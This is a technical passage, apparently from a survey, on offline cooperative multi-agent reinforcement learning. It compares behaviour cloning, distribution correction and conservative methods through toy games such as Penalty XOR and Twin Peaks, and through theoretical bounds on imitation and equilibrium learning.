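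Conservative methods gave uneven results. In both groups' experiments, OMAR reached an optimum on the AB and BA dataset but chose BB on the three-action dataset. CFCQL, a version of conservative Q-learning that penalises each agent's unrecorded actions separately, had a lower average score than cloning on each of Liu and colleagues' three datasets (−0.64, −0.38 and −0.73). OMIGA, which applies its conservatism through each agent's local value, scored about the same as cloning (0.00, 0.21 and 0.05).

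### Why a critic can prefer the worst joint action

ICQ is designed to stay within the data, but its factorised critic leads it to choose BB. In the simplest factorisation, the team's value is the sum of one value per agent. On the three-action dataset, giving A a value of 0 and B a value of 1 for both agents fits every recorded reward exactly (0 for AA, 1 for AB and BA). The same values predict 2 for BB, but its true reward is −2. Because B has the higher value for each agent, the team chooses BB, the only joint action missing from the dataset.

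QMIX mixes the agents' values more flexibly but has the same problem. Raising one agent's value never lowers the total. AB earned more than AA, so the second agent must value B above A, and BA earned more than AA, so the first agent must too. Any QMIX network that fits the data therefore leads both agents to choose B.

When the dataset also contains BB, the sum can no longer fit all four rewards. The closest fit predicts 1 for AA, 0 for AB and BA, and −1 for BB, so the team chooses AA and earns 0. With only AB and BA in the data, any sum that fits both rewards gives the two agents the same preference between A and B, so they choose AA or BB unless they are indifferent. These calculations agree with all of ICQ's reported choices, although ICQ's critic is more complicated than a sum.

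Fu and colleagues prove the general result for XOR. A factorised critic finds the best joint action by combining each agent's best individual action, so it must either assign one optimum a higher value than the other or give all four joint actions the same value. They also fitted VDN, QMIX and the more flexible QPLEX directly to the four payoffs, and none reached zero error. More data would not help, because these critics cannot represent the payoffs.

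OMAR reaches BB for a different reason, since each of its agents learns its own critic and treats its teammate as part of the environment. Matsunaga and colleagues attribute the failure to each agent assuming that its teammate plays A two-thirds of the time. That assumption alone doesn't explain the failure in Penalty XOR, because an agent that knew all the payoffs would expect $\frac13$ from A and $\frac23-\frac23=0$ from B, and would choose A. The failure also depends on BB being missing from the data. There, B was always followed by a reward of 1 and A by an average of 1/2, so B looks better to each agent separately.

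### Dilution by poor data

Penalty XOR is difficult because it has two equally good conventions. Poor data can also make behaviour cloning perform badly when there is only one right answer, but distribution correction works much better in that case.

Suppose three agents each have five actions and only one joint action is correct. One-sixth of the data comes from experts, who always play it, and the rest comes from agents that choose uniformly at random. The correct joint action makes up

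$$\frac16+\frac56\cdot\frac1{5^3}\approx0.173$$

of the data. Each agent's own correct action makes up $\frac16+\frac56\cdot\frac15=\frac13$ of its record. Three clones that sample independently therefore all get it right with probability $(\frac13)^3\approx0.037$, less than a quarter of the rate in the data they copied.

Perfect correction solves this case because it removes every wrong joint action and leaves only the correct one, which separate agents can copy without coordinating. Imperfect correction also helps, but it must weight each correct sample about 14 times as much as a wrong one for the three sampling clones to succeed half the time.

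A much simpler remedy is for each agent to always take its most common recorded action instead of sampling. The correct action has a frequency of 1/3, against 1/6 for each of the others, because the experts' choices concentrate on it while random mistakes are spread over many actions. The team therefore plays the correct joint action every time, without using rewards or weights.

That remedy fails when the poor agents tend to make the same mistake. If they always play the same wrong joint action, each wrong individual action has a frequency of 5/6. Clones that sample their actions still get the answer right about once in 216 attempts, but clones that take the most common action never do. This is the simplest form of policy collapse, in which a team settles on a poor joint action and never leaves it. Even if each poor agent takes one particular wrong action only 36% of the time and spreads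 the rest evenly over its other four actions, the wrong action is as common as the right one. Above 36%, it is more common.

Correction helps here, and deterministic agents need less of it than sampling agents do. If the poor samples all show the same wrong action, deterministic agents choose the correct one once each expert sample has more than five times the weight of a poor sample. Sampling agents would need a ratio of about 19 to succeed even half the time.

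The result in Penalty XOR also depends on whether agents sample their actions or always play the most common one. On the three-action dataset, A is the most common action for both agents, so deterministic clones play AA and earn 0. If correction removes AA and the data contain slightly more AB than BA, the most common action becomes A for the first agent and B for the second. The corrected team plays AB and earns 1, so correction beats imitation. A small imbalance between the conventions is enough if the agents estimate the frequencies accurately, but two networks trained on an almost even split could easily learn different conventions.

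With more agents, combining each agent's most common action can produce a joint action that matches no convention in the data. Suppose three agents succeed when exactly one of them chooses B, and the data contain BAA, ABA and AAB equally often. Each agent chose A two-thirds of the time, so deterministic clones all choose A and fail. Distribution correction can't help, because every recorded joint action was already optimal.

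### How learning gets stuck at a poor equilibrium

A method that uses rewards can collapse even when the dataset includes the best joint action. Liu and colleagues show this with a game in which two agents each choose from three actions. The reward is 5 if both choose A, 10 if both choose B, 20 if both choose C, and −20 if their choices differ. In the balanced dataset, both agents chose uniformly at random. In the imbalanced one, each agent independently chose A 80% of the time, B 10% and C 10%.

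| Method | Reward on balanced data | Reward on imbalanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | −9.79 | −3.47 |
| OMAR, CFCQL, OMIGA and AlberDICE | 20 | 5 |
| InSPO | 20 | 20 |

Every method that used rewards beat behaviour cloning by a wide margin, because two cloned policies that sample their actions fail to match most of the time on the balanced data and about a third of the time on the imbalanced data. But on the imbalanced data, most of the methods that used rewards got a reward of only 5.

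Calculating an agent's best response shows why. If its teammate plays A with probability $p$ and C with probability $q$, the agent's expected payoff is $25p-20$ from A and $40q-20$ from C, so it prefers C only if $q > 5p/8$. With balanced data, $p = q$, so the agent prefers C. With imbalanced data, the expected payoff is 0 from A and −16 from C, so the agent moves towards A. Its teammate then has even more reason to play A, and the team settles at a Nash policy with a payoff of 5.

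Liu and colleagues designed InSPO to avoid this problem. It updates agents in turn, as AlberDICE does, but each update reweights only recorded actions. It also adds a bonus for keeping the policy random, which partly offsets the data's influence. When the bonus is as strong as the penalty for leaving the data, an eightfold difference in how often two actions appear counts as only 2.8-fold. Without the bonus, InSPO also stayed at the poor equilibrium, and it failed on the three-action Penalty XOR dataset when agents were not updated in turn.

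Naive distribution correction should do well in this game, although Liu and colleagues didn't test it. The joint action CC makes up only 1% of the imbalanced data and AA 64%, but at $\alpha=1$ a CC sample gets $\exp(15)$, or about 3.3 million, times the weight of an AA sample. Almost all the weight therefore goes to CC, which separate agents can easily copy. So naive correction, which fails in XOR, should also avoid the suboptimal outcome where AlberDICE gets stuck. Weighting whole joint actions works when one is clearly best, but if the main difficulty is choosing between equally good ones, the method that works is updating agents in turn.

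### Best response under data

Turn-taking methods calculate each agent's best response to what its teammates would do now. Many offline methods simplify this by using the teammates' recorded actions. Tilbury and colleagues call this "best response under data" and identify it in MADDPG (a widely used method with a critic for the whole team), CFCQL and a version of OMAR with centralised training. They isolate its effects in games where two agents each choose a number and a known formula gives the reward.

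The simplest of these with any interaction has reward $R=a_xa_y$, so the team does well when both numbers are large and have the same sign. Writing $\theta_x$ and $\theta_y$ for the agents' current actions, the correct direction of improvement is

$$(\theta_y,\ \theta_x),$$

because each agent should move according to its teammate's current action. Under best response to the data it becomes

$$(\bar a_y,\ \bar a_x),$$

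where the bars denote averages over the dataset. The current policies have disappeared from the formula. Wherever the team starts, it moves in the same fixed direction.

In one of Tilbury and colleagues' examples, the recorded actions are spread uniformly between −1 and 1, but by chance they average −0.02 for the first agent and 0.04 for the second. The first agent therefore keeps increasing its action and the second keeps decreasing its own, from all three starting points tested. If actions are limited to ±1, the team ends at $(1,-1)$ with a reward of −1, the worst possible. A clone that plays the average recorded action would get about −0.0008. The team fails despite good coverage of the joint actions because a tiny bias in the averages determines the outcome.

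The same rule does much less damage online. Tilbury and colleagues trained MADDPG online and varied how much past experience it stored. With a small memory, the teammates' sampled actions were close to their current ones, and the team took an almost direct route to a high reward. With larger memories, the team took detours, but new experience eventually corrected them.

The harm also depends on how strongly the agents interact. With $R=a_x+a_y$, each agent should increase its action whatever the other does, so best response under data is exactly right. With $R=-(a_x-a_y)^2$, which rewards agreement, each agent converges to its teammate's average recorded action. The gap between their actions is the same as if each had played its own average, so they earn the same reward as two clones that do so.

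There are still good reasons to use recorded teammates. Tilbury and colleagues note that replacing them with the teammates' current policies has worked poorly in earlier offline experiments, probably because it cuts the link between learning and the data. In *Partial Action Replacement*, Jin and Montana (2025) give a theoretical argument for changing only some agents' actions at a time and leaving the rest as recorded. They prove that if the agents acted independently when the data were collected, the distribution shift grows in proportion to the number of agents whose actions change, which leads to a tighter bound on the critic's error. Their method, SPaCQL, weights each kind of replacement by the critic's uncertainty, and it performed best on data with this independence. Expert XOR data don't meet this condition, because one agent's action determines the other's. A more accurate critic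 also doesn't prevent the failure above, which occurred even though the agents knew the reward formula exactly.

### Twin Peaks: how good data can mislead

The Twin Peaks game has reward

$$R=-A(a_x^2+a_y^2)-B(a_xa_y)^2+Ca_xa_y.$$

With $A=1$, $B=4$ and $C=5$, the team earns its maximum of 0.5625 when both agents play 0.612 or both play −0.612. These are two incompatible conventions, as in XOR, but here the agents can also choose from a continuous range of actions between them.

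Let $m$ be the average of the teammate's recorded actions and $v$ their variance. As Tilbury and colleagues work out, an agent that follows best response under data stops changing when its average gradient is zero. With these values of $A$, $B$ and $C$, that happens when its action is

$$\frac{5m}{2+8(m^2+v)}.$$

The variance appears only in the denominator, so the learned action moves towards zero as the variance increases. The table applies the formula to data in which each agent's average action is exactly the optimum, 0.612.

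| Variance of recorded actions | Learned action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.612 | 0.5625 |
| 0.25 | 0.437 | 0.428 |
| 1 | 0.235 | 0.154 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.020 |

At this average, only data with no variation lead to the optimum. A larger dataset with the same average and variance would give the same result, because the formula depends only on those two quantities. With other averages, the data can vary somewhat and still lead to the exact optimum, but never with a standard deviation above about 0.1.

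Cloning does better here if the clones play the average recorded action. They choose 0.612 and earn a reward of 0.5625 at every variance in the table. Clones that reproduced the full spread of the data would have an expected reward of about −8.4 if the two agents' recorded actions varied independently with variance 1. As in the dilution example, much of cloning's success comes from discarding the variation in the recorded actions.

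Best response can beat cloning when the data are consistent but suboptimal. If both agents always played 0.3, clones would earn 0.24, while best response would move both agents to 0.55 and earn 0.54. More generally, suppose both agents' data have the same average $m$, between 0 and 0.612, and variance $v$. Best response earns more than playing $m$ if $m^2+v$ is below 0.375, the square of the optimal action, and less if it is above. When $m$ is 0.3, the two earn the same at a variance of 0.285.

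Both methods fail when the actions in the data average zero. Suppose both agents play 0.612 in half the episodes and −0.612 in the other half, and every episode earns the maximum reward. The average action is then zero, so both the clones and the best-response agents end at $(0,0)$, where the reward is 0.

### Making the data follow the policy

Best response under data would work if the sampled teammates behaved like the current ones. Tilbury and colleagues therefore propose Proximal Joint Action Prioritisation (PJAP), which samples recorded behaviour more often when it resembles what the team would now do. Its priority for a recorded sample or episode is

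$$\max\left[\exp(-k d^2),\ \epsilon\right],$$

where $d$ is the distance between the recorded and current joint actions, $k$ determines how quickly the priority falls with distance, and the small number $\epsilon$ keeps distant samples available. If the selected teammates' actions cluster tightly around their current values, their average matches the current action and their variance is close to zero. The update is then nearly the correct gradient.

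When the Twin Peaks data were centred on the optimum, MADDPG with PJAP found the optimum at every variance Tilbury and colleagues tried, while MADDPG alone found it only at zero variance. They also added PJAP to MADDPG with conservative Q-learning on a simulated running robot whose joints are split between two agents. Over ten training runs on each of two datasets, one Good and one mixing Good with Medium, PJAP brought the sampled actions closer to the current policy, and they report that it reduced miscoordination there too.

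PJAP can only choose among samples in the dataset, and with many agents there may be none near the current joint policy. It also needs a sensible measure of distance. Tilbury and colleagues used the total absolute difference between actions, averaged over an episode in the robot task, and acknowledge that a good measure is harder to find when actions have more dimensions. They update only some of the priorities at a time because recalculating all of them after each training step would take too long.

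Hedman, Tessera and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, generate new data instead. They train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic samples through a series of small corrections, on the recorded team episodes. They then steer it towards episodes that the current team would be likely to produce. The target distribution is

$$\tilde p(\tau)\ \propto\ p_D(\tau)\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_t\log\pi(\mathbf a_t\mid\mathbf o_t)\Big),$$

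where $\tau$ is an episode, $p_D$ is the distribution of recorded episodes, $\mathbf o_t$ contains the agents' observations at step $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering. The first factor keeps the generated episodes close to the data, and the second makes them follow the current policy. As the team changes, so does its training data.

CODA reached the optimum in both the $a_xa_y$ game and Twin Peaks. Hedman and colleagues compared it with MADDPG trained on the original data, on data generated without steering, and on data generated with steering towards high rewards. All three ended at $(0,0)$ in Twin Peaks. In the $a_xa_y$ game, steering towards high rewards also appeared to work, but only because one agent reached the limit of its allowed actions and the other then moved along the boundary to a good corner.

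The results on simulated robots were less clear. Hedman and colleagues trained a version of MADDPG with a behaviour-cloning penalty and averaged the scores over 16 training runs. For the two-agent running robot, CODA improved scores most on the Replay and Good datasets, but on Good all three methods scored between 7,186 and 7,208 with standard errors above 20, so there was little to gain. On the Poor dataset, the original data gave a score of −65, CODA's steered generation 716 and unsteered generation 2,714. Steering also failed to beat unsteered generation on the Medium dataset. Hedman and colleagues suggest that as the policy improves, the episodes it would produce move outside what a weak dataset covers. Unsteered generation may help there by providing more variety. They didn't include plain behaviour cloning in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether either kind of generated data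 beats imitation.

### What one-step games cannot show

A one-step game has no later states, so errors can't compound and no action can lead the team to a state the data doesn't cover. Distribution correction also becomes just a filter on reward, so comparing it with cloning in these games leaves out the tasks where looking ahead would help most.

Later steps can also make mismatches less harmful. Suppose two agents must choose between two conventions, can see when they have failed, and may try again. If each chooses at random, they succeed on half their attempts and need two attempts on average. A mismatch causes a short delay instead of the −2 in Penalty XOR. Bridge, the multi-step version of XOR, is partly like this, since each agent can see where the other has moved. Agents can also use their observations to settle the choice beforehand, for instance by always letting the agent nearer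 the exit go first.

The games also make correction look easier because their rewards are known exactly, whereas real methods have to estimate advantages or train critics from limited, noisy samples. Tilbury and colleagues list the known reward, the lack of states and the restriction to two agents as limits on their conclusions.

We also can't learn from invented games how often real tasks contain rival conventions. Liu and colleagues argue that StarCraft battles mostly lack them because the units have nearly identical local goals, and that factorised critics suit these battles for that reason. A method that fails badly in the XOR game may therefore do well in StarCraft.

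## What has been proved about imitation and correction

Theorems can cover longer tasks and limited data, which the calculations for one-step games do not. They bound how far a trained policy falls short of its target. Most of the relevant theorems concern a single agent, and most of the rest concern players whose interests may conflict. A cooperative team has one reward, as a single agent does, but its members choose their actions separately, so only parts of each theory apply to it. The bounds omit constant factors, and often logarithms, so putting numbers into them shows how the guarantees scale but not how much a particular team would lose.

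### Copying a single expert

The basic guarantee for behaviour cloning concerns one agent that sees the full state. The expert is deterministic, and the clone keeps a table of what the expert did in each state at each time step. Let $|S|$ be the number of states, $H$ the number of steps in an episode and $N$ the number of recorded expert episodes, with a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. The imitation gap, which is the expert's expected total reward minus the clone's, is then at most of order

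$$\min\left(H,\ \frac{|S|H^2}{N}\right).$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* derives this bound from the states missing from the data. The clone copies the expert perfectly in every recorded state, so it can go wrong only in an unrecorded one. At each step, the chance that the expert is in an unrecorded state is at most of order $|S|/N$, because a state that the expert visits often is almost certain to appear in the data. Over $H$ steps, the chance is at most of order $|S|H/N$, and a clone that reaches an unrecorded state loses at most $H$ points.

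For a task with 100 states and 50 steps, the formula limits the loss to 250 points with 1,000 episodes. That is more than the 50 points available, so it guarantees nothing. With 100,000 episodes the limit is 2.5 points, or 5% of the maximum. If the task were twice as long, the same 100,000 episodes would guarantee a loss of at most 10 points out of 100.

No other offline method can improve on this in the worst case, because the lower bound has the same form. That bound holds even for a learner that can act in the environment for $N$ episodes and ask the expert what to do in each state it reaches. Knowing the transition probabilities does help. In *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) prove that, in tasks where a wrong action leads to a state with no reward and no way out, a method that matches the expert's visit frequencies loses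 at most about one point, however long the task. But such matching needs a model of the environment or fresh interaction, which an offline learner doesn't have.

The factor $H^2$ also depends on learning a separate rule for each time step. Foster and colleagues obtain their linear growth from a more general bound for deterministic experts, of order

$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{N},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward in an episode and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, one of which must be the expert's. With a separate table for each step and $|A|$ actions, $\log|\Pi|$ is $H|S|\log|A|$, which brings back the factor $H^2$ when $R=H$. With one table for all steps it is only $|S|\log|A|$. In the example with 100,000 episodes, five actions and a single table, the formula gives about 0.08 points instead of 2.5. If the only reward is one point for success, the bound doesn't depend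 on the length of the task at all.

The proof uses the chance that the clone and the expert disagree at any point in an episode. They visit the same states until they first disagree, so this chance is the same whichever of them is acting. If few of the expert's episodes contain a disagreement, then few of the clone's do either, and each one that does loses at most $R$.

This argument fails for an expert that randomises. Foster and colleagues show that the gap then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ instead of $1/N$, and that its size depends on how much the expert's random choices affect its return. With dense rewards, the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy can again grow as $H^2$. Mixed data resemble the record of a demonstrator that randomises, so copying them accurately takes more episodes, and the behaviour being copied is also worse.

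Some of this theory extends to teams. If every agent sees the full state and the expert team is deterministic, each recorded state shows one action per agent, so separate clones reproduce the joint action exactly there. The $|S|H^2/N$ bound still holds, with $|S|$ counting the states of the whole team. Two robots with 100 positions each have 10,000 joint positions, so the guarantee needs 100 times as much data as for one robot. If the expert team alternates between AB and BA, as in the XOR game, Foster and colleagues' bound doesn't apply to separate clones, because no factorised policy matches the expert.

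### Adding poor episodes to expert ones

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset*, ask when a single agent should clone extra data of lower quality. In their model, a share $\eta$ of $N_{\text{tot}}$ episodes comes from a deterministic expert and the rest from another policy. A clone trained only on the expert episodes has the usual gap, of order $|S|H^2/(\eta N_{\text{tot}})$. A clone trained on everything has a gap of at most order

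$$(1-\eta)\,(V_E-V_\beta)+\frac{|S|H^2\log N_{\text{tot}}}{N_{\text{tot}}},$$

where $V_E$ and $V_\beta$ are the expected returns of the expert and the other policy. The first term arises because a clone of the mixture reproduces its average quality, and more data cannot reduce it. The second is the cost of unrecorded states, which does shrink as the extra episodes fill in the table. Li and colleagues prove that the first term is unavoidable in some environments, so cloning everything is worse in the worst case.

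With 100 states, 50 steps and a million episodes of which 1% are expert, the expert-only bound is 25 points. The bound for the combined data is about 3.5 points plus 99% of the difference in return between the expert and the other policy, so it is lower if that difference is less than about 22 points. If 10% of the episodes are expert, the expert-only bound falls to 2.5 points, and the extra data help only if they are nearly as good as the expert's. Either bound may be loose, so the exact crossover is unreliable, but extra data help most when expert data are scarce.

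The harm from poor actions depends mostly on where they occur. A wrong action in a state the expert visits does harm because the clone learns it alongside the right one, but wrong actions elsewhere don't affect a clone that stays on the expert's path. Li and colleagues show that cloning all the data has the same guarantee as cloning the expert data alone if the policy that produced the rest never enters the expert's states. If the other policy is as good as the expert, cloning everything is better because all the episodes count as expert data.

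The bound for combined data doesn't extend to factorised policies, because agents cloned separately can combine actions from different records. Suppose ten agents earn 1 only if they all take the expert action, and 10% of the records show them all taking the same wrong one. A single controller cloned from these records earns 0.9 on average, as the bound predicts, but ten clones that sample their actions independently earn $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. When the share of poor data is small, the team of $n$ agents loses almost $n$ times as much as the single controller, so multiplying the bound by a constant that doesn't depend on $n$ can't make it hold for every team size.

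Li and colleagues also analyse weighted behaviour cloning. They train a classifier to distinguish the expert data from the combined data and convert its output $c$ into the weight $c/(1-c)$. With unlimited data, this weight equals the expert's visit frequency divided by that of the combined data, so it is a correction weight whose target is the expert's policy.

With limited data and a classifier that treats every state-action pair separately, the weights produce the same policy as cloning the expert data alone. Any pair that appears only in the extra data gets a weight of zero, even if the expert would have acted that way, and the remaining weights exactly reproduce the expert frequencies. The weights can improve the policy only if the classifier generalises, so that it gives weight to good extra samples because they resemble the expert's.

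Li and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the trained classifier ranks every good sample above every bad one, so a suitable cut-off keeps all the good data. First, each sample must have features from which a linear rule can separate good samples from bad ones. Second, the best separating rule must come close to minimising the training loss. This isn't guaranteed, because training labels the good extra samples "combined data", which pushes the classifier to score them low. Li and colleagues give a one-feature example where the second condition holds, but they note that it is hard to check in practice because it depends on the dataset. In their own experiments they set the cut-off to zero, so bad samples keep some weight.

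### When rewards should make the difference

Recorded rewards offer another way to separate good behaviour from bad. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares cloning with a conservative method for a single agent. It assumes that the discounted return of an episode is at most 1, as in a task that the agent completes once or not at all. In its bounds, $N$ is the number of recorded steps, $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective length of the task, and $C^*$ is the largest ratio of the optimal policy's visit frequency to the data's. $C^*$ is 1 if all the data come from the optimal policy, and at most 2 if half do.

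| Method | Bound on the loss relative to an optimal policy, without logarithms |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | $\dfrac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\dfrac{\lvert S\rvert H}{N}$ |
| Conservative method | $\sqrt{\dfrac{C^*\lvert S\rvert H}{N}}+\dfrac{C^*\lvert S\rvert H}{N}$ |

The conservative method subtracts a penalty from each action's reward, with larger penalties for actions that have fewer records. With high probability, its value estimates therefore stay below the true values, so it can't choose an action because of a lucky overestimate. How far it falls short of the optimal policy depends on the penalties along that policy's path, which are small if the data cover the path well, even if the data elsewhere are poor.

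With 100 states, an effective length of 50, a million steps and $C^*=2$, the conservative bound is 0.11. The cloning bound is about 25, which guarantees nothing when the maximum return is 1. But if the optimal half of the data could be labelled, cloning only that half would have a bound of 0.01. On these figures, rewards are most useful when nobody knows which samples are good.

For purely optimal data, Kumar and colleagues prove that no offline method can improve on the cloning rate in general, since all methods are equally ignorant about unrecorded states. They identify several circumstances that favour reinforcement learning:

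- The data are noisy, with $C^*$ above 1 by more than about $1/\sqrt N$.
- The task is long and its rewards are sparse.
- The agent starts from different states than the expert did.
- Only a few states are critical, in the sense that most actions there are costly mistakes.

A robot can take many routes across an open room, but it must steer precisely through a doorway. A method that uses rewards can learn that many actions in the open room are good enough, while cloning uses the data to reproduce the expert's exact choices. Kumar and colleagues prove that, in this case, a method that constrains the policy to stay near the data has an advantage over cloning, provided that critical states, such as the doorway, make up at most a fraction $1/H$ of visits and that the data cover every state and action.

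They also argue that noisy data can be better than the same amount of expert data, because noisy data include mistakes and recoveries, which expert data seldom contain. If the noisy data cover every state and action that the optimal policy visits often well enough, they derive a bound of order $\sqrt H$ on the loss of the conservative method, compared with $H$ for cloning expert data. This supports their argument less than it appears to, because their choice of coverage level makes the bound at least $\sqrt H$ however much data there is, but under the same assumptions no policy can lose more than 1. The theorem compares how two bounds grow and doesn't guarantee that the conservative method performs well.

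The experimental evidence is stronger. On three simulated robot manipulation tasks, CQL trained on noisy expert data succeeded 86%, 90% and 92% of the time, while cloning an equal amount of expert data succeeded 15%, 17% and 33% of the time. When both methods used expert data, CQL usually did no better than cloning unless it was carefully tuned. In a large maze, also using expert data, CQL never succeeded even after tuning, while cloning succeeded about 5% of the time.

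Kumar and colleagues also consider filtered cloning, which copies only the episodes with the highest returns. Filtering lowers $C^*$ but leaves fewer samples, and it discards useful parts of failed episodes, which reinforcement learning can reuse. Another method estimates the values of the data's policy and improves on that policy once. They prove that repeated improvement can do much better than a single improvement when the data's policy is poor and the task is long.

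For a team, $C^*$ depends on how the poor behaviour enters the data. If an optimal team produced half the episodes, $C^*$ is at most 2 for any number of agents. If each of ten agents independently made the optimal choice half the time, the optimal joint action appears on average once in 1,024 samples, so $C^*$ is at least 1,024. The amount of data the conservative method needs grows in proportion to $C^*$. The method learns a deterministic policy, so agents that all see the state could each carry out their own part. But the theorem assumes a separate value for every joint action. It doesn't cover the factorised critics used in practice, which can give a higher value to a joint action missing from the data than to those in it.

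### Which joint actions the data must contain

Theoretical work on multi-agent learning usually aims for a Nash equilibrium, which needs different data. In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) prove that when one player's gain is the other's loss, the data must cover both the equilibrium and every unilateral deviation from it, in which one player does something else while the other keeps to the equilibrium.

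In a two-player game, one player chooses between $a_1$ and $a_2$ to raise the payoff, and the other chooses between $b_1$ and $b_2$ to lower it. The data include payoffs of 0.25 for $(a_1,b_1)$, 0.5 for $(a_1,b_2)$ and 0.75 for $(a_2,b_2)$, but none for $(a_2,b_1)$. If the missing payoff is 0, the equilibrium is $(a_1,b_1)$, and if it is 1, the equilibrium is $(a_2,b_2)$. The data are the same in both cases, so any strategy an algorithm chooses misses the equilibrium by at least 0.25 in one of them.

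*Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* (Cui and Du, 2022) shows that coverage of unilateral deviations is also sufficient for any number of players. Consider one state and ten players with five actions each. A deterministic equilibrium has 40 unilateral deviations, so the data must cover 41 of the 9,765,625 joint actions. The amount of data needed grows with the sum of the players' action counts, here 50, instead of their product. The method needs less data because it estimates the value of a whole strategy directly. Adding up separate error allowances for each joint action would be far more cautious than necessary.

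A cooperative team doesn't need this coverage to earn a high reward. In the three-action matching game, where CC earns 20 and AA only 5, cloning earns 20 from a dataset that contains only CC. The coverage also doesn't guarantee a high reward. A dataset with AA and all its unilateral deviations meets the condition because AA is an equilibrium, but it contains no data on CC and could leave the team earning 5. For a team, Kumar and colleagues' requirement that the data cover a good joint policy is closer to what matters.

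### Matching the expert's reward and resisting deviations

In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) distinguish closing the value gap from closing the regret gap, two goals that coincide for a single agent. The value gap is how much less an agent earns when everyone follows the learned policy than when everyone follows the expert's. The regret gap is the difference between the two policies in how much an agent could gain by deviating. They consider a mediator, such as a navigation app, that recommends an action to each agent. If the agents always obey, imitation reduces to the single-agent problem over joint actions, and the usual methods can close the value gap.

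The regret gap can remain large even if the learned policy matches the expert's visit frequencies exactly. Tang and colleagues construct a game with a state that is never reached when agents follow the expert's recommendations, but that an agent can reach by deviating. The data don't show what the expert would recommend there, so the learner may recommend something that rewards the deviation. The resulting regret can grow in proportion to the length of the task, even with unlimited expert data. The remedies are expert data that cover every state, or an expert the learner can question.

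The members of a fully cooperative team share one reward and run the policies they were trained to run, so the relevant measure is the value gap. Any deviation that helps one agent helps them all, so if the team's return is within ε of the best possible, no member can gain more than ε by deviating. Regret matters if the agents have different owners or can change their policies for their own benefit. Even for a team that keeps its trained policies, though, Tang and colleagues' reduction is too optimistic, because it relies on a mediator to coordinate the agents' random choices.

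Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, give the first bound on how much data cloning needs to approach an equilibrium. For two players with opposed interests and $N$ episodes from an equilibrium expert, the total incentive to deviate is at most of order

$$\frac{C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{|S|\,|A|}{N}},$$

where $|A|$ is the larger of the two action counts. The coefficient $C$ measures how far a deviation could take the game from the recorded states. It compares how often each state occurs when one player exploits the other's clone and how often it occurs in expert play. If exploitation raises a state's frequency from 1% to 50%, the ratio is 50, and offsetting it in the bound takes 2,500 times as much data. If exploitation can reach a state that the expert never visits, $C$ can be infinite. Freihaut and colleagues prove that in some games of this kind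 every offline imitation method fails, even if it knows the transition probabilities.

*Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement for linear Markov games, where known features of each state and action determine the rewards and transitions through linear formulas. Its coefficient compares features instead of individual states, so it can be small where $C$ is infinite. An unrecorded state causes less trouble if its features resemble those of recorded ones. The features must still distinguish situations that call for different actions. Identical features for every state and action would minimise the coefficient but could describe almost no real game. The theorem assumes all the data come from an equilibrium expert, so it doesn't cover mixed-quality data.

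Bergerault and colleagues prove a bound of $n\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ on lost reward, which applies directly to a cooperative team with factorised policies. There is no such general bound on the incentive to deviate. If each expert's policy is the best choice whatever the others do, the incentive is at most $2n\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. Otherwise, the bound has an extra term for how sharply an agent's best response changes when the others make small errors. In some games, a tiny error changes the best response completely, and the bound becomes trivial.

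In one of their counterexamples, two agents on a cooperative team visit all three states of a game exactly as often as the expert pair does, but reach them through different joint actions. The experts receive an average reward of 2/3 per step, while the imitators receive −1. Matching only how often a team visits each state, even perfectly, therefore doesn't guarantee a good reward.

### Factorised policies, mixed quality and estimated weights together

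None of these results deals with all three difficulties that a theorem about distribution correction for teams would have to address together: the agents choose separately, the data mix good and poor behaviour, and the learner estimates the weights from those data.

| Result | Several agents choosing separately | Mixed-quality data | Error in estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, weighted cloning | No | Yes | Yes, if the features separate good from bad |
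| Kumar and colleagues, conservative method | No | Yes | No weights |
| Cui and Du, equilibrium from covered deviations | Yes | Yes | No weights |
| Freihaut and colleagues and Viano and colleagues, cloning an equilibrium | Yes | No | No weights |
| Bergerault and colleagues, bound on lost reward | Yes | No | No weights |
| AlberDICE, convergence to a Nash policy | Yes | Yes | No, assumes exact solutions |
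| ComaDICE, best factorised fit to weighted data | Yes | Yes | No, takes the weights as given |

These theorems also assume that every agent sees the full state, except for ComaDICE's result about fitting local policies. If an agent has only a local view, two situations that call for different actions may look the same to it, and even unlimited expert data would not help it tell them apart.

Combining the existing results gives only a very weak bound. Suppose the best policy is deterministic and correction removes most of the poor behaviour, leaving a share $q$ of the remaining weight on wrong actions in each state that the expert visits. Each agent's cloning error, as Bergerault and colleagues measure it, is then at most $2q$, so the team loses at most $2nq/(1-\gamma)^2$. For ten agents with $\gamma=0.99$ and $q=0.001$, this bound is 200. Rewards in that paper lie between −1 and 1, so no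 two policies can differ in value by more than 200 anyway. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than a tenth of that range would require $q$ to be at most one part in 10,000.

Actual losses may be far smaller, since the bound assumes that every error does as much damage as possible. Tightening it would require a measure of how well a team recovers from one member's mistake, similar to Kumar and colleagues' critical states. It would also require a bound on $q$ for weights that a neural network estimates from a limited record. Li and colleagues' separation theorem is the nearest result, but it covers only one agent and a linear classifier. Bergerault and colleagues leave combining suboptimal episodes with expert ones to future work.

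## Experiments that vary data quality when rewards are recorded

The theorems bound only the worst case, so we need experiments to measure how much poor data lowers a trained team's performance. The most useful ones keep the task fixed and change the dataset, but datasets that differ in quality usually differ in size and coverage too.

### Adding random play to flawless play

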